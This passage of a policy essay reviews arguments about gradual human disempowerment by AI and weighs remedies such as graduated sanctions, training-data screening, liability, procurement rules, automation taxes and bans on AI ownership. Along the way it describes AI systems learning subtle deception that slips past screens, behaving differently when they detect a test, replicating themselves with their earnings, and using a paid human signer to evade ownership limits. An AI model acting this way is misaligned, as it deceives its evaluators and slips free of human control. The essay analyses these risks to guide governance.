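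Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to decline along with them. That safeguard disappears if AI systems can spread such an ideology without human followers.

Selection makes reliance on AI harder to resist. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that a solution in one area can cause problems in another. For example, if a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people stop depending on employers and start depending on a government that no longer needs them.

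Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to please taxpayers. The evidence on such states is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic, but others, such as Michael Ross, find that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country that already has strong courts and elections may be able to keep them after its government stops needing taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and ministries, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its citizens even for that.

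*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But people who lose their jobs still have votes for some time, and may use them to interrupt that progress. They could also use AI systems to understand what is happening and to organise, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. Property is a weaker defence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started out owning most of what mattered but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

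The argument that AI would weaken one important reason to serve people seems right. The speed of this change matters a great deal, because voters with thirty years to respond can change many laws, but a government that automates its police within three years might not let them do so.

### Rules inside companies

Harré proposes treating the rules inside companies as competitors too. A set of rules spreads if the companies that adopt it do well after paying for monitoring and enforcement. He builds on Ostrom's design principles and works through graduated sanctions in a prisoner's dilemma where the payoffs are years in prison. Defecting saves a player one year, whatever the other does, but each earlier defection adds to the penalty for defecting again. If each adds 0.4 years, the first three defections still shorten the player's sentence, but the fourth lengthens it. Harré expects AI agents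 that plan ahead to stop defecting sooner, because each defection increases the penalty for later ones.

Such a rule needs a reliable record of who did what. People can't easily take on a new identity after three offences, but a company can delete an AI agent and start an identical copy with a clean record. The record should therefore follow the company that runs the agent.

A good rule also dies out if it puts the companies that adopt it at a disadvantage. Suppose a rule earns a company 5, costs it 7 and saves the public 20. Companies that adopt it lose 2 and grow more slowly than the rest, so the rule disappears. A government can prevent this by paying companies that adopt the rule more than 2, by fining those that don't more than 2, or by imposing the rule on everyone.

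### Changing what AI markets reward

**Training and evaluation targets** directly affect which behaviour survives. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of the company's models on election material, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media. A government could require developers to screen training data for deception in those areas too.

Screening also selects for whatever the screen misses. Suppose honest pitches win 50% of their contests and deceptive ones win 60%, and a checker removes suspicious winners before the model learns from them. If the checker catches 90% of crude lies but only 10% of subtle ones, the model learns from 50% of honest pitches, 6% of crude lies and 54% of subtle ones, so training teaches it to lie subtly. Tests of finished models have the same weakness, and a product can behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's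 diesel cars did for years.

A country with a large market can probably sustain such rules alone, since many developers would rather train one model for everybody than one for each country. If a small country imposed them alone, developers might not release the model there. A coalition of small countries would need a common test and evaluators who keep changing it.

**Liability** changes the selection criterion by making companies pay for harm after it occurs. Harré mentions strict or proportional liability for harm caused by companies' AI systems. Suppose an AI agent earns a company 100 by misleading customers, who lose 150. If victims can prove negligence 40% of the time, the company expects to pay 60 and keeps the agent. Under strict liability, they only have to prove that the agent caused the loss. If they succeed 80% of the time, the company expects to pay 120 and drops the agent.

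One country can impose this liability without putting its own exporters at a disadvantage, as long as liability depends on where the harm occurs. Foreign sellers then face the same rule in that country, provided they have assets its courts can reach. Countries in a coalition could help by enforcing each other's court judgments. A company could try to evade liability by running the agent through a subsidiary with little money and letting the subsidiary go bankrupt, so the law would have to require insurance. Liability does much less about gradual disempowerment, because if a ministry lawfully replaces its clerks with AI, there is no obvious injury for a court to compensate.

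**Procurement standards** use government purchases to reward companies. Harré mentions scoring bids partly by how well the proposed AI would complement people's work. Governments in rich countries spend roughly an eighth of GDP on purchases. If keeping people in charge adds 5% to a company's costs, and the government pays 10% extra for an eighth of the company's sales, the premium covers only a quarter of the added cost. The company would earn more by keeping people in charge of only its government work and automating the rest.

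One country can pay the premium from its public budget as long as taxpayers agree. This is harder in defence, because a government that buys slower weapons to keep soldiers in charge may lose a war to one that doesn't, so it would want verified limits on its rivals first. Bidders can also game the standard by hiring people who approve whatever the AI proposes.

A first step towards **taxes on replacing people** is to stop the tax system from subsidising automation. Harré takes up the economist Daron Acemoglu's proposal to tax labour and capital more equally, so that companies don't automate just to save tax. Suppose a worker will do a job for 75 and a machine can do it for 85. With a tax of 25 on the worker and 5 on the machine, the company pays 100 for the worker or 90 for the machine, so it buys the machine even though the machine uses more resources. With a tax of 15 on each, the company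 pays 90 for the worker or 100 for the machine, so it keeps the worker. A country gains from this change even if no other country makes it.

Saving the job gets much harder if the machine's cost falls to 40. The company then pays 55 for the machine, and only an extra tax of more than 35 will save the job. The country gives up 35 worth of resources for every job it protects, and its rivals can spend those resources on growth. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and if only some countries bear the cost, the countries whose people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies.

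A coalition that taxes AI could borrow from the global minimum tax that more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021. If a large company pays less than 15% on its profits in one country, other countries may collect the difference, so the company gains little by moving there. But in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules, and many of the leading AI companies are American. A tax on AI would also need a definition of AI, which companies could get around by relabeling their software or keeping a few idle employees to show that they hadn't replaced anyone.

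**Limits on ownership and legal standing** would stop AI systems from accumulating their own resources. An AI agent that earns 20% more than it costs in each period, and may spend the surplus on copies of itself, can double its numbers in four periods without anyone's approval. If it couldn't own anything, a person or company would have to decide each time whether to pay for more copies. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons.

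A country gives up very little now by banning AI ownership of companies, because hardly anybody would profit from legal recognition of such ownership. It may give up more later, and a single small country could then undermine the ban by registering companies that AI systems effectively own, much as Panama and Liberia register ships that rarely visit them. Ports deal with this by inspecting foreign ships whatever flag they fly. Members of a coalition could likewise refuse bank accounts and contracts to any company without a human owner who answers for its decisions. An AI system might still pay somebody a small fee to sign whatever it drafts, so inspectors would need to find out whether the owner could overrule it and had ever done so. The ban also doesn't slow the competition between human owners, who may each hand over more decisions to AI because the others do.
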